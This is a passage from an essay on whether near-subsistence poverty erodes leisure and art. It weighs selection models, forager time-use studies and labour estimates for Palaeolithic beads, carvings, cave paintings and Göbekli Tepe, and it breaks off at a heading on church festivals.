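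If living standards didn't rise, productivity in flowers and in bread must have grown at the same pace for some ten thousand years. Wu says that population grew at least a thousandfold in that time, which seems too high, since the usual estimates imply a 100- to 250-fold increase. Even with the lower figures, equal growth would be a remarkable coincidence, especially as Wu gives good reasons to expect faster progress in flowers. For instance, craftsmen could keep trade secrets, while a farmer who found a better crop could hardly stop the neighbours from planting it.

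Wu's explanation is selection between groups through migration. If one of many identical villages discovers a better way to grow flowers, people from the others move in until bread is so scarce there that life is no better than at home. From then on, the flower village has more deaths than births, and a steady stream of newcomers makes up the difference. They bring their old techniques and tastes, which dilute the local ones. Hardly anyone moves the other way, so the village's skill with flowers doesn't spread, while migrants do carry skill with bread to new places.

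Something like this happened in European towns. Between 1600 and 1650 the urban population of northern Europe grew by 0.32 per cent a year, although deaths exceeded births by 0.33 per cent. Migrants from the countryside made up the difference.

Wu simulated a world of a hundred regions to see whether such a process could hold back living standards everywhere. In the simulation, productivity grew twice as fast in flowers as in bread. Average living standards rose about tenfold in ten thousand years if nobody migrated, or if migrants left their techniques behind. When migrants brought their techniques with them, the upward trend disappeared, even if only one person in a thousand moved each year to a neighbouring region twice as rich.

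The last result depends on assuming that newcomers' techniques replace local ones even when they are worse. Wu thinks this might describe a barbarian invasion but overstates the effect of peaceful migration. When Wu reran the simulation with people who adopted only better techniques, living standards rose slowly and levelled off after about 20,000 years. People have been farming for less time than that, so under peaceful conditions the theory predicts slow improvement throughout the period of stagnation that Wu set out to explain. Selection also weakens when cheap trade lets people buy flowers without moving, or when they can learn techniques from books.

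Wu's treatment of tastes matters more for value erosion than any of this. Wu argues that selection works on tastes as well as techniques, but the formal models hold tastes fixed. People in every simulated region devote the same share of their land and labour to flowers, from the first year to the last. The simulations can explain why that land and labour yielded so few flowers, but they don't model people losing interest in flowers or giving them up to produce more bread. They also can't show whether selection would eliminate flowers altogether, because Wu added a rule that speeds up progress in flower production wherever flowers become scarce.

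The towns in Wu's example could also keep their culture despite having more deaths than births, as long as people kept arriving and took up the local tastes. Wu notes that assimilation would slow the dilution of that culture. Complete assimilation would stop it, and people raised in thrifty villages would then support the town's theatres.

Wu admits that the theory is a tautology. By definition, a luxury adds to individual welfare but reduces the group's ability to compete, so competition between groups must limit it. We can't tell from the definition which practices are luxuries. A harvest dance that makes neighbours more willing to fight for each other might not be one, because it could help the group compete.

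Wu makes an exception for what the paper calls provincial luxuries, so many practices would escape the effect of migration even if they were pure luxuries. Everyone wants meat and comfort, but only people who belong to a culture want its particular songs or care about its gods, so outsiders don't migrate to get them. Wu uses this to explain why poor societies had such varied cultures while their material lives were so alike. On this view, leisure and good food are more exposed than ritual. But the exception covers only migration. A cult that uses a lot of food or labour still reduces the number of people the land can feed, and a people with fewer soldiers may lose a war to neighbours who have no interest in its gods.

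### Land, rules and changing conditions

The outcome of competition between groups also depends on how land is divided between them. Chu (2022), in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, models two groups of foragers, the larger of which occupies more land. If a group's share of the land rises in proportion to its numbers, the group that wants children more, or can raise them with fewer resources, drives the other to extinction. If its share rises less than proportionally, both groups survive. The shrinking group loses people faster than land, so its land per person rises until its members have enough food to replace themselves.

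Chu's condition makes a large difference to the festival example. Suppose one group gives a tenth of its output to festivals, another gives nothing, and each starts with half the land. If the borders never move, the celebrating group ends up 81 per cent as large as the other. If a group four times as large as its neighbour would hold only twice as much land, the celebrating group ends up about two-thirds as large as the other. If a group ten times as large would hold nearly eight times as much land, the celebrating group shrinks to about an eighth of the other's size. It disappears only if land is held in exact proportion to population. Mountains, treaties or respect for a neighbour's fields could therefore permanently preserve a custom that uses up output, even if nobody outside the group shares it.

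*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil, proposes protections of this kind for the rats on his island. Rats who own the island in common could agree to limit what they consume and punish those who break the agreement. With private plots, some rats could limit their families and live well while the rest of the island is crowded. The post concedes that private plots help only as long as the rats respect each other's rights. In Chu's terms, such plots fix each group's share of the land. A limit on births would work differently, by preventing thrifty rats from turning their savings into offspring.

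Dropping Alexander's assumption of pure selfishness helps here mainly because kinder rats would be more willing to agree on and enforce such rules. The post also points out that Malthus wrote only about the desire for children and limited resources, while Alexander added the evolutionary pressure that makes the rats give up art. In the derivation, too, poverty alone doesn't eliminate any festivals as long as everyone keeps the custom.

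A different objection is that conditions change too often for one way of life to keep winning. The blog post *Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that perfect competition doesn't exist and that no choice stays the best one in an uncertain and changing environment. This is a serious problem for an advantage of 0.1 per cent a year. An epidemic that killed half of the thrifty families and spared the others would undo nearly 700 years of gains. Such bad luck should strike the celebrating families just as often, so over tens of thousands of years it would roughly cancel out and the small advantage would still decide the outcome. Over a few centuries, luck would matter more. And if festivals helped people in some periods, for instance because guests at a feast later shared their food in a famine, the celebrating families would have the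 advantage in those periods, and thrift might never win.

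## How much free time did foragers have?

In July 1964, the anthropologist Richard Lee began recording when each adult left a camp in the Kalahari Desert to look for food and when they came back. The camp was at Dobe, a water hole in Botswana, and its people were Ju/'hoansi foragers, whom Lee called the !Kung. Over four weeks, adults went out for food an average of 2.4 days a week. At six to eight hours a day, that is about 15 to 20 hours a week, and later writers have quoted both figures.

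Until then, most anthropologists had believed that foragers toiled from dawn to dusk and had no time left to create culture, as we would expect if people with so little were deprived. Marshall Sahlins argued the opposite in *The Original Affluent Society*, an essay that grew out of comments he made at a conference in 1966. He defined an affluent society as one in which people can easily satisfy all their wants, and he thought foragers managed this by wanting little. From Lee's figures and others, he concluded that adult foragers spent three to five hours a day on food. He also quoted an estimate that the Hadza of Tanzania needed less than two hours a day to get food, and suggested that they had turned down farming to keep their leisure.

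If Sahlins was right, foragers owned very little but had a great deal of free time. Songs and stories take time but hardly any goods, so this kind of poverty would not have kept foragers from making them.

### What counts as work

Lee's first count covered work away from camp but left out cooking, cracking nuts, collecting firewood and making tools. He published a fuller tally in 1979. Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) reworked the figures for food and housework in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, and *Primitive Affluence*, an essay sympathetic to Sahlins, gives Lee's totals. The two sets of figures differ by the time spent making and mending things.

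| Hours a week at Dobe | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 |
| Making and mending tools, clothes and shelter | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Housework, including cooking | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 |

The total is more than twice the famous figure. Much of the extra work went into making food edible. A Ju/'hoansi forager could gather 12 kilograms of mongongo nuts, the camp's main plant food, on an average six-hour trip. The nuts contained about 11,400 kilocalories, but roasting them took another hour and cracking them took ten. The anthropologists Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell calculated in 1981 that this processing cut the yield from 1,900 kilocalories per hour to 670.

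Even the longer list leaves out childcare. On the other hand, people can listen to a story while they crack nuts, and a table that puts each hour under one heading doesn't show the overlap.

### Short surveys and longer hours elsewhere

Sahlins's other main evidence came from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where McCarthy and McArthur recorded the hunting and gathering of four Aboriginal groups in 1948. At Fish Creek people spent just under four hours a day on food, and at Hemple Bay just over five. *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (Kaplan 2000) collects the reasons to distrust these numbers. The observations lasted eleven days at Fish Creek and only four at Hemple Bay. The Fish Creek group consisted of nine adults with no children to feed. They came from a mission station and were used to eating flour, rice and sugar. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired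 of wild food that they threatened to leave and buy the foods they were used to.

Altman, an anthropologist who later kept records in Arnhem Land for 296 days, thought that affluence there was "more a modern than an original phenomenon". The people he observed in 1979 and 1980 spent even less time on wild food, 2.9 hours a day for men and 2.3 for women. But as Kaplan notes, even Australians whom others call traditional hunter-gatherers now use cars and shotguns and buy some of their food. Their short hours are therefore weak evidence about people who had none of these.

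Lee's four-week survey in July can't represent the whole year, because it ended at the beginning of August, just as the leanest three months were starting. Lee himself wrote that during those months the Ju/'hoansi had to work harder and harder to eat well, or else accept worse food.

Some other foragers worked longer. Among the Aché of Paraguay, whom Kim Hill, Hawkes and others studied, men spent 7.5 hours a day getting and preparing food and making tools, and women spent 6.5. In the figures Kraft and colleagues gathered from fourteen forager societies, the Aché have the highest average for both sexes together, at 7.0 hours, and Altman's group has the lowest, at 2.6. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, only the men had short hours. They spent about two hours a day on food, while the women spent about four.

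Kraft and colleagues correctly say that their results contradict the idea that foragers work about 15 hours a week. But their average for the fourteen societies is 4.5 hours a day, within Sahlins's range of three to five. His estimate of the time foragers spent getting food has held up much better than his claim that they had little other work.

### Three newer measurements

The Hadza look far busier in recent data than they did to Sahlins. Kraft and colleagues used nearly 64,000 spot observations of 314 Hadza adults in sixteen camps, made between seven in the morning and seven in the evening in 1995–96 and 2003–05. They estimate that men worked about 50 hours a week and women about 40. Other forager men in their sample worked about 33 hours and women 28. But the Hadza figures include making tools, fetching water and firewood, and eating, which most of the other studies leave out, so the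 comparison doesn't show that the Hadza work much harder than other foragers.

The study mainly aimed to find out how much energy people gain for their effort. A few Hadza, and a few Tsimane from Bolivia, who farm as well as hunt, wore a portable device that measured their oxygen use while they dug, chopped or walked. Kraft and colleagues combined these measurements with records of how long people worked and how much food they produced. They found that humans use more energy to get food than other great apes do, but take less time. Wild apes spend seven or eight hours a day getting food. A Hadza man of forty produces about twice as much food energy as his own body uses, and a male chimpanzee would have to forage for more than fourteen hours a day to do the same.

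Growing food produced more calories per hour of work than foraging but did not shorten the working day. Across the whole sample, people who grew crops in gardens and small fields got about 2,160 kilocalories an hour, compared with 730 for foragers. They worked 4.1 hours a day on food and foragers worked 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated gain per hour is rough because few of the societies have hourly figures, and those figures vary enormously.

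A Malthusian would expect the extra food to support more children, and the birth rates are consistent with that. Tsimane women have an average of 9.1 children and Hadza women 6.2. But if cultivators became more productive and had more children while working the same hours, their leisure did not increase, but it did not erode either.

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, define work much more broadly, to include childcare, housework and cooking. They used 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small societies. Anthropologists had collected these between 1972 and 1987 by visiting at random times and noting what people were doing. Men who did no commercial work, such as growing crops for sale or working for wages, worked about 45 hours a week. Men whose work was entirely commercial worked 10 to 15 hours more. Women worked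 about 53 hours whether they took part in markets or not. A comparison with fourteen industrialised countries gave similar results.

So men who lived outside the market had perhaps ten more free hours a week than men in modern economies, while women had hardly any more than modern women. Both still had a good deal of free time. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so 53 hours of work leaves nearly 60 for meals, visits, ceremonies and rest.

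Only one of the eight societies, the Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, lived mainly by foraging. The Efe worked less than people in all but one of the other societies, but the sample included just 43 of them. Bhui and colleagues don't claim that markets cause longer hours, since people who trade differ from people who don't in many other ways.

Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, avoided part of this problem by comparing ten camps of a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. The share of work outside camp that was not foraging ranged from zero to 80 per cent, and most of this other work was farm labour. The researchers recorded what everyone was doing four times a day, in daylight, producing 10,706 observations of 359 people. The 142 adults spent 35 per cent of daylight hours at leisure (socialising,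 resting, playing or sleeping), 29 per cent working outside camp, 24 per cent on chores and 12 per cent looking after children.

The more a camp had turned to farming and other outside jobs, the less leisure its adults had. By these estimates, adults in a camp where 80 per cent of work was non-foraging had about 15 percentage points less leisure than adults in a camp that only foraged, or nearly two hours out of a twelve-hour day. The gap was about 22 points for women and too small to distinguish from zero for men. With only ten camps, the true difference for all adults could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points.

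This seems to contradict the finding that cultivators and foragers work equally long. But few Agta own rice fields. They mostly plant and harvest for other people, so the extra work may come from hired labour rather than farming itself. That would fit Bhui and colleagues' market explanation, except that in their data it was men who worked longer hours.

The Agta study also contains a hint of selection. Dyble and colleagues cite earlier work that found higher fertility, but also worse health and more child deaths, in the more settled and agricultural camps. If the extra births outnumber the extra deaths, the camps with the least leisure will raise the most children, as the erosion claim predicts.

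### Leisure, recovery and enforced idleness

Hours worked don't measure how tiring the work was. Bhui and colleagues estimate that men in subsistence economies may use the most energy of anyone, although they work fewer hours than men in market economies. *Interindividual Variation in Chronic Inflammation in Northern Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2026), a comparison of three villages, also found less strenuous physical activity where people had closer ties to markets. Some of the time subsistence workers spent resting may have been recovery from work. Yet *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, which measured the Hadza's daily energy use, suggests that foragers need no more energy than people in Western countries, and that traditional farmers need more. Like Sahlins, it describes the foragers' workload as moderate.

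Some rest is also involuntary. A man lying under a tree at noon may be enjoying himself, waiting for the heat to pass, or too hungry to walk. Kaplan mentions the Mundurucu of Brazil, who hunted and gardened. They had plenty of leisure when torrential rain made hunting impossible, but they went hungry. An observer who records all of these cases as "resting" will make a hungry camp look affluent.

One way to tell chosen rest from forced rest is to compare seasons. People who rest most when food is plentiful probably choose to, while people who rest most when it is scarce probably have no choice. People at Dobe worked harder as food ran short, so by this test at least some of their free time was real leisure. By the same test, the Mundurucu probably had no choice about resting on wet afternoons.

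Altman and Nieuwenhuysen suggested that foragers might stop work early in good times because they gained nothing by collecting more than they could eat. Aboriginal clans moved often, and most of their food would rot or was too awkward to carry. A few hours of work a day were enough in a normal year, but in a year of flood or drought everyone might work all day and still not find enough.

The earlier calculation, in which a population that works 10 per cent less ends up smaller, assumes that another hour of work always yields more food. If the extra food would only rot, a family that keeps digging until dusk has no more to eat than its neighbours and raises no more children, so selection can't favour the extra work. Sharing weakens selection further, because a hunter who never takes a day off feeds other people's children as well as his own. Kraft and colleagues point out that humans are the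 only primates who can take days off from looking for food, because others in the camp will bring some back.

People can use idle time for culture even when they would rather not be idle. If rain stops a hunt, the hunters can spend the afternoon singing without giving up any food they could have caught.

### What people talked about at night

The amount of free time foragers had doesn't show how they used it, but most Agta leisure was at least sociable. Adults had another adult close by for 72 per cent of it, and about half of these encounters were with people not related to them by blood or marriage.

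The best evidence on what foragers talked about comes from the Ju/'hoansi. In *Embers of society*, Wiessner (2014) compared daytime and nighttime talk in 174 conversations from her 1970s notes, and added 68 translated texts. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reports that 122 of the conversations took place during the day, which leaves 52 at night. Most of the 174 involved at least four or five adults and lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

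During the day, 31 per cent of the conversations were about practical matters such as hunting plans and tools, and 34 per cent were complaints, criticism and quarrels. Jokes made up 16 per cent and stories 6 per cent. At night around the fire, 81 per cent were stories. According to The Namibian's *When Bushmen sit around a fire, what do they talk about?*, practical talk fell to 4 per cent and complaints to 7 per cent. Wiessner told the Los Angeles Times that daytime talk was often rather nasty, but that at night people "would mellow out and talk about the past".

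These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many evenings passed without a story. Two people talking quietly would not normally have counted, and 52 conversations is a small number. Still, when a group of Ju/'hoansi adults sat talking at night, they were usually telling stories. If storytelling counts as art, this is hard to reconcile with Hanson's suggestion that people near subsistence gave themselves over to art only rarely.

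Other foragers seem to have used the night in similar ways. Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples with little violence, summarises Wiessner's comparison with published accounts of 60 hunter-gatherer societies. In those accounts, night was "prime time for entrance into imaginary worlds of the supernatural".

Wiessner emphasises that firelight lengthened the day without taking time from the search for food. Nobody can track an antelope or find nuts in the dark, so an hour of stories used up only some firewood and some sleep. A family that went to bed early would hardly have raised more children as a result, so there would have been little selection against storytelling. The stories are also weaker evidence about what people would sacrifice for culture, since people had to give up so little for them.

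The time-use studies miss nearly all of this because their counts of leisure end at about the time when the Ju/'hoansi began their stories. The observers of the Agta worked in daylight, those of the Hadza stopped at seven in the evening, and the data that Bhui and colleagues used don't cover the night either.

### Can living foragers stand in for past ones?

All these people lived in the twentieth or twenty-first century, in contact with farmers, traders and governments. Much of this contact saved them work. Metal tools speed up many tasks. During his survey, Lee also twice drove people to nut trees they could not have reached on foot, though he later adjusted his figures for this.

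Trade saves the Agta even more. Dyble and colleagues report that they sell or exchange about 28 per cent of their foraged food by weight, and half of their meat and fish. They get about 1.4 kilograms of rice for a kilogram of meat, which gives them two and a half times the calories. Trading fish gives them three and a half times. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* puts the overall gain at about three times. If the food they trade has about as many calories per kilogram as the food they keep, every 100 calories they forage become about 156. Without trade they would have to forage roughly 50 per cent more to get the same calories, and much of the extra time would have to come out of their leisure.

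Other effects of contact may have made life harder. Farmers and states have taken much of the best land, and Kraft and colleagues note that some modern environments may be more depleted than those of the past. The Agta make up about 5 per cent of the population in their area, live inside a nature park, and depend on national policies about land and indigenous rights. Sahlins pointed out that his figures came from people in marginal places. Foragers on rich coasts and river plains may have had even more leisure, but his figures alone don't establish that.

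In the Malthusian model, foragers on better land might not have had more free time than people in the desert, since their population could grow until each person had to search just as long for a meal. Free time depends on how crowded the land is for its quality. The land of the foragers whom anthropologists met may have been unusually uncrowded for its quality, because the populations that Gurven and Davison studied were growing at a rate that past foragers can't have sustained.

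If forager populations boomed and crashed as Tallavaara and Jørgensen believe, the last generations before a crash probably worked much longer for their food than the people at Dobe did in July. They would have had less free time by day, and hunger would have forced more of that free time on them. Their evenings would have changed less, because even hungry people can't hunt or dig in the dark, though they may have had to crack nuts while they listened.

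## How much work did foragers put into art, burial and monuments?

The stories that the Ju/'hoansi told by firelight took little work and left nothing for archaeologists to find. Carved ivory can last forty thousand years, and people can estimate how long a piece took to make by copying it with stone tools. The estimates are rough, but they help show how much time foragers spent on art.

### The beads at Sunghir

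About 34,000 years ago, foragers at Sunghir, near the Russian city of Vladimir, buried a man and two children in clothes covered with mammoth-ivory beads. *Diversity and differential disposal of the dead at Sunghir* (Trinkaus and Buzhilova, 2018) reports about 3,000 beads on the man, 5,000 on a child of about twelve and 5,400 on a child of about ten. The children's grave also held 16 ivory spears, the longest nearly two and a half metres. The older child wore almost 300 fox canines. A fox has four canines, so these came from more than seventy foxes.

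*Ivory Bead Ornaments from the Sungir Paleolithic Site* (Khlopachev and Gavrilov 2025) distinguishes eight types of bead, which the makers alternated or arranged by size to give the strings a rhythm. It dates the site to between 30,000 and 26,000 radiocarbon years ago. Radiocarbon ages in this period are several thousand years younger than calendar ages, so the older end of the range agrees with the usual date, while the younger end would make the graves a few thousand years more recent.

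The best-known labour estimate appears in *Sungir*, a page on the amateur archaeology site Don's Maps that reproduces a text apparently by the archaeologist Randall White. In experiments, each bead took more than an hour to make, so the man's beads would have taken more than 3,000 hours and each child's more than 5,000. The text also describes a kind of assembly line in which the makers scored each blank across both faces before drilling it, so that the finished beads would interlock on the string.

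An hour per bead may be too long for someone who had made thousands of them. The children's beads were also about a third smaller than the man's. Pôle Préhistoire's *Ivory beads* attributes the popularity of such beads across ice-age Europe to how simple and quick they were to make.

### What the beads cost in food

Kraft and colleagues found that adults in fourteen forager societies spent an average of 4.5 hours a day getting food. At that rate, a band of 25 people, 15 of them adults, would need 67.5 hours of work a day to feed everyone. At an hour each, 13,400 beads took as much work as feeding that band for about 200 days.

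Food was only part of a forager's work. In Lee's fuller tally from Dobe, which includes housework and toolmaking, adults averaged about 42 hours a week. At that rate, 15 adults work about 33,000 hours a year, and the work on the beads equals 41 per cent of that total. The table also covers the case where practised makers needed only a quarter of an hour per bead.

| | One hour per bead | Quarter of an hour per bead |
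|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 13,400 | 3,350 |
| Days of food for the band | 199 | 50 |
| Share of a year's work, if made in one year | 41% | 10% |
| Share of each year's work, if made over ten years | 4% | 1% |

Ten years is more plausible than one. Trinkaus and Buzhilova think people wore the beaded clothes while alive, either every day or on special occasions. Stone Pages reports that the archaeologist Vladislav Zhitenev found signs of long wear on some ornaments, while others looked hurriedly made for the burial. Over ten years, even the higher estimate comes to about fifteen minutes a day for each adult.

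The band need not have lost 200 days of food, because people could have done much of the work when nobody could hunt. Midwinter nights at Vladimir last about seventeen hours. Some of the makers may also have been too young to hunt. Popular Archaeology's *Adornments told about the culture of prehistoric people* reports that one of the ivory disks in the children's grave is so clumsy that a child probably made it. But the calculation leaves out the spears, the armbands and the search for tusks. People in ice-age Russia must also have needed far more clothing and fuel than people in the Kalahari.

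Both Sunghir children had tooth enamel defects showing that their growth was repeatedly interrupted, which hunger or illness can cause. The younger had short, bowed thigh bones, and Trinkaus believes the older was bedridden. Their band still put more than three-quarters of the beads into the clothes of these two children, at least one of whom probably brought in very little food. We can't tell whether anyone was making beads during the periods when the children's growth was interrupted.

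### The Lion Man and the flutes

The Lion Man is an ivory figure 31.1 centimetres tall, with the head and forelegs of a cave lion and the lower body of a man. It comes from Hohlenstein-Stadel cave in the Swabian Jura in southwestern Germany. Kind, Ebinger-Rist and colleagues (2014), in *The Smile of the Lion Man*, identified the soil layer in which excavators had found its pieces in 1939, and radiocarbon-dated a bone from that layer to between 39,000 and 41,000 years ago.

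The experimental archaeologist Wulf Hein carved a copy of the Löwenmensch with stone tools, a project described in Hein and Wehrberger's *Löwenmensch 2.0* (2012). In *"Useless" art*, a BBC Radio 4 page, Hein gives the time as "about four hundred hours then I stopped counting". He concludes that the community must have released the original carver from hunting and fishing.

Four hundred hours is about 1 per cent of the imaginary band's yearly work, or enough foraging to feed it for six days. A carver working eight hours a day would have needed other people's food for fifty days. But one who carved for an hour each evening could have finished in thirteen months without missing a hunt, so the figure doesn't show that anyone was freed from other work. It also comes from a single modern carver. *Innovative Osseous Technologies of the Early Upper Palaeolithic of the Swabian Jura* (2025) reports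 that people in the region used ivory for hunting equipment as well as art, so the original carver may have had more practice.

Neil MacGregor, a former director of the British Museum, asked why a community on the edge of subsistence would put so much time into a statuette. A blog hosted by the Orkney Archaeology Society disputes the premise that the community was so close to subsistence. The Lion Man is evidence that hungry people made art only if something else shows that its makers were hungry. A band with a modest surplus could also easily spare six days' worth of food.

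Some of the oldest known musical instruments come from the same caves. Kind and colleagues report flutes of bird bone or mammoth ivory from three of the four Swabian caves with figurines, in layers between 35,000 and 40,000 years old. A bird's wing bone is already hollow, so making a flute from one might take a few hours. To make an ivory flute, a carver had to split a rod, hollow out both halves and join them with an airtight seal. That must have taken much longer, but probably still a tiny share of a band's year. Learning to play leaves no trace, but it could easily have taken more time than making the instrument.

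### How old is cave art?

The oldest securely dated cave art is a faint hand stencil at Liang Metanduno, on the Indonesian island of Muna, off Sulawesi. It is at least 67,800 years old, according to a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Somebody made it by blowing pigment around a hand pressed against the rock. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can You See the Faded Outline of a Hand?*, the fingers may then have been reshaped to look like claws.

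Archaeology Magazine's *Mark of the Human* (2026) explains the dating. A mineral crust slowly forms over the pigment and traps a little uranium, which decays into thorium at a steady rate. The ratio of the two gives the age of the crust. This is a minimum age for the stencil underneath, which could be thousands of years older.

The oldest known picture of a scene is also on Sulawesi. The painting, at Leang Karampuang, shows human-like figures interacting with a pig and is at least 51,200 years old. Researchers dated it by using a laser to map uranium and thorium in fine detail across the crust (*Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago*, 2024). The same technique raised the minimum age of a hunting scene in another cave, Leang Bulu' Sipong 4, from 43,900 to about 48,000 years.

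A hand stencil at Maltravieso in Spain may be older than the Muna stencil. *Exploring the utility of Geometric Morphometrics to analyse prehistoric hand stencils* lists its age as about 70,000 years, with a margin of error that reaches down to 66,700. If that age is right, Neanderthals probably made it, since modern humans reached Europe much later. Other archaeologists have disputed the date. Uranium dissolves in water, so a crust that has lost some of it will look older than it is. This can happen in any cave, which is why Griffith University, whose researchers worked on the Muna stencil, describes the Muna stencil as the oldest *reliably* dated cave art.

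A hand stencil takes a few minutes to make, so its great age isn't evidence of much effort. The length of the tradition is more useful evidence. People on and around Sulawesi were making rock art at least 67,800 years ago and still making it about 20,000 years ago, a span of nearly 48,000 years. In the earlier example, a habit that reduced surviving children by 1 per cent per generation went from nearly universal to rare in 23,000 years. Painting was still practised after twice that time. The later painters may not have descended from the earlier ones, so this isn't a clean test of selection, but it suggests that painting either had little effect on how many of its makers' children survived or brought the makers some benefit.

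### The labour in Chauvet and Lascaux

In 1994, explorers in southern France discovered Chauvet cave, which has more than 420 images on its walls. Archaeologists first judged from the style that the images were much younger than the Lion Man. Radiocarbon dates then persuaded many of them that the charcoal drawings came from the Aurignacian, the culture that made the Lion Man. Pettitt and Bahn argue in *A short chronology for Chauvet cave* that the drawings are younger than the Aurignacian.

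Lascaux, in the Dordogne, has over 500 painted and 1,500 engraved images and signs. Gittins and Pettitt, in *Is Palaeolithic cave art consistent with costly signalling theory?*, estimate that the work took "hundreds of hours of repeated effort", often in the dark and in awkward positions. They base this on the number of images and how difficult they were to make, rather than on timing someone copying them.

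The estimate of 500 hours for 2,000 images looks low, because it allows only fifteen minutes per image. That might be enough for a quick engraving but not for a painted bull several metres long. At an average of two hours each, the images would have taken 4,000 hours, about as long as a band of 25 would spend getting food over two months. The images at Chauvet would have taken 840 hours at the same two-hour average.

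Painting also needed supplies. Excavators have found about 130 stone lamps at Lascaux, and one of the black pigments may have come from the Pyrenees, 250 kilometres away. If one person fetched it on foot, the round trip would have taken about three weeks, but it may instead have passed from band to band. The artists must have used wooden supports for some of the higher images, although Gittins and Pettitt suspect that other writers exaggerate the scaffolding. Pettitt's attempts at engraving suggest that the artists wore out many flint tools.

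The physical effort was probably modest. Gittins and Pettitt cite an experiment in which copying Californian rock art took less energy than gardening or walking outdoors. The work at Lascaux was also spread out. Several groups probably met there in certain seasons, and the dates point to at least two phases, one around 22,000 years ago and another some time between 21,000 and 17,000 years ago. Even if four bands of 25 had made every image in a single year, 4,000 hours would have been only 3 per cent of their work. But none of these totals include the years of practice the artists needed to develop the skill that makes the paintings astonishing.

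### Göbekli Tepe

About 11,500 years ago, people in what is now southeastern Turkey began raising T-shaped limestone pillars at Göbekli Tepe. The tallest are about five and a half metres high and weigh around ten tonnes. Many of the pillars have carvings of animals such as foxes and snakes. The builders lived on wild plants and animals.

Unlike beads, which one person can make alone on winter evenings, a pillar of this size takes many people working at the same time. Suppose that quarrying, carving, moving and raising one of the largest took twenty people sixty eight-hour days, or 9,600 hours. These numbers are invented, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. For a single band of 25, this would equal the work of getting 142 days of food and 29 per cent of a year's total work, and hardly anyone would have been left to hunt. Shared among ten bands, it would equal the work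 of getting two weeks of food and 3 per cent of a year's total work.

The pillars are therefore better evidence of how many people could gather and eat in one place than of how much each person gave up. The surrounding country was rich in gazelle and wild cereals, and people in the region took up farming not long afterwards. Most foragers didn't have that much food nearby and could not have kept a large workforce together for weeks, however much they wanted a monument.

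### Did art shrink in hard times?

If poverty makes people drop art, there should be less of it from the worst periods. The Last Glacial Maximum, roughly 26,000 to 19,000 years ago, is the obvious test in Europe, because ice sheets covered the north and people abandoned much of the land south of the ice. The first phase of painting at Lascaux falls within this period. Gittins and Pettitt, citing the archaeologist Clive Gamble, treat it as well known that art flourished during times of climate stress in the late ice age.

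But the painters themselves may have eaten well, even if the harsh climate made the period terrible for Europe as a whole. Southwestern France was a refuge whose valleys probably offered plenty of reindeer and perhaps salmon. The people who lived there grew tall, and most of the known French cave art comes from the same area. Crowding could also explain why so much art is found there. If bands from a wide area moved into a few valleys, those valleys would fill with art even if nobody painted more than before. To rule this out, archaeologists would need to know the amount of art per person, but their population estimates are very uncertain.

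Lasting cold doesn't have to mean lasting hunger either, because in the Malthusian model food per head recovers once the population has shrunk. Hunger should be worst while the population is falling. Archaeologists can rarely date a painting closely enough to place it in such a decline, let alone in a single famine. *Responses of Upper Palaeolithic humans to spatio-temporal variations in resources* describes food in ice-age Europe as often unreliable, so the painters must have lived through lean years. They may have stopped painting in all of those years and started again afterwards, and we couldn't tell from the caves.

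The other cases don't show a pattern either. According to Trinkaus and Buzhilova, the Sunghir burials date from a slightly warmer interval, when people could dig into ground that was otherwise frozen. If Chauvet is as old as the Lion Man, its artists worked at least 13,000 years before the worst of the cold, but a younger date could put some of them much closer to it. The European evidence shows that thousands of years of severe cold did not end art, but it doesn't show whether hungry people made less of it.

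### What archaeologists can't see

Durable objects are a small and unrepresentative part of what foragers made, so they reflect only part of the hours foragers gave to art. *The effects of climate change on the Pleistocene rock art of Sulawesi* reports that the island's oldest paintings survive only where the cave surface had hardened, so we can't know how much art has been lost from softer walls. Wooden carvings, painted skins and feathers have almost all rotted, and songs and dances left nothing except a few flutes. Even ivory is easy to miss. The excavators of 1939 collected only the larger fragments of the Lion Man, and nobody recognised them as a figure with an animal's head until 1969. Kind and colleagues later recovered 575 more pieces of ivory, many only millimetres long, from the soil the excavators had thrown back.

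The evidence also comes disproportionately from certain places. Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, note that ornaments, instruments and lavish burials are best documented in southern and central Europe, although these practices aren't unique to Europe and probably didn't begin there. Archaeologists have been digging in European caves for more than 150 years. Places with abundant food also attracted larger groups, who stayed longer and left more behind. We know least about foragers on poor land, who would provide the best test of the effects of deprivation.

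Famous finds can make ordinary lives look richer than they were. After Sunghir, the most heavily beaded burials of the era have only 600 to 700 beads, made of pierced shells and teeth. Even if each bead took an hour, which is probably too long for a shell, making them all took about as much work as getting ten days of food for the band. Archaeology Magazine's *Early Human Burials Were Mostly Simple* (2013) reports on a study of 85 burials from across Eurasia, in which elaborate graves were the exception. Most people left no known grave. At Sunghir, excavators also found a thigh bone loose among the remains of the camp, from someone who seems to have received little or no formal burial.

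The camp also held clusters of ivory beads, apparently from discarded clothing, along with pierced fox teeth and small stone pendants. None of these were grave goods. They suggest that people at Sunghir wore ornaments in daily life and threw them out with their old clothes. This is better evidence of how much time ordinary foragers could spare for ornaments than 10,000 beads in one grave.

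## How much did poor farmers spend on festivals and worship?

For European farmers, unlike foragers, we have lists of the days on which they had to stop work. Historians can combine these with wage accounts and court records to estimate how much of the year ordinary people kept free of work. It is harder to tell how much of that time they spent on worship and feasting, and whether they would have done so if nobody had made them.

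### The church calendar

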